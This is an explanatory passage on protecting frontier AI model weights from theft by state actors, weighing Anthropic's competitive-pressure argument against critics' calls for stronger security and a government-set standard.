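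Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to become harder, for reasons listed by ai.rud.is. The company keeps adding computing sites run by providers with uneven security, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. Measures against distillation and anonymous use also make theft relatively more attractive, because they block easier ways to access an unguarded model.

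Critics reply that the companies could already be doing more. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that they should "frankly be required to do a lot more", The Free Press Journal reports. Rosen's proposed improvements are isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more strictly and restricting employees' access. A company can do much of this itself, though it would slow development. Thezvi objects to Anthropic leaving states out of its security standard when it has an unreleased model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, whose theft would be "extremely bad".

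The two sides are partly talking about different security levels. RAND's "not possible" referred to SL5. SL4 would take an estimated two to three years and cost a great deal, but most of it consists of things a company can buy, build or forbid. The main obstacle to SL4 is that a company that accepts the delay may fall behind rivals that do not. A private company could therefore do much more to defend against states, as the critics argue, but competition discourages it from doing so, as Anthropic says.

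A government could change that by holding every developer to the same standard, which would remove much of the disadvantage of going first. Anthropic favours outside governance of all frontier developers but wrote in February 2026 that government action on AI safety had been slow. The standard would not bind foreign competitors unless their governments adopted it too.

Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. A company that knew which methods a foreign agency was using could focus on those instead of guarding equally against everything. Government testers with experience of such operations could also attempt the dummy-weight test with a skill few private firms could match.

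The US government already uses some Claude models in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. According to the February risk report, everyone who uses them there has a security clearance and works on an accredited network. A developer can therefore place a finished model in a government-approved environment. However, the most capable of these versions was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not Anthropic's best model at the time. Anthropic also said it did not monitor how people used these versions, so it had less oversight of them.

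Government involvement does not guarantee security, as the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management showed. It could also leave the public with less information, because officials would probably classify any assessment that drew on secret intelligence. They could still publish the security level each developer had reached and the date of the last test, which would give outsiders more information than two unnamed sources can.
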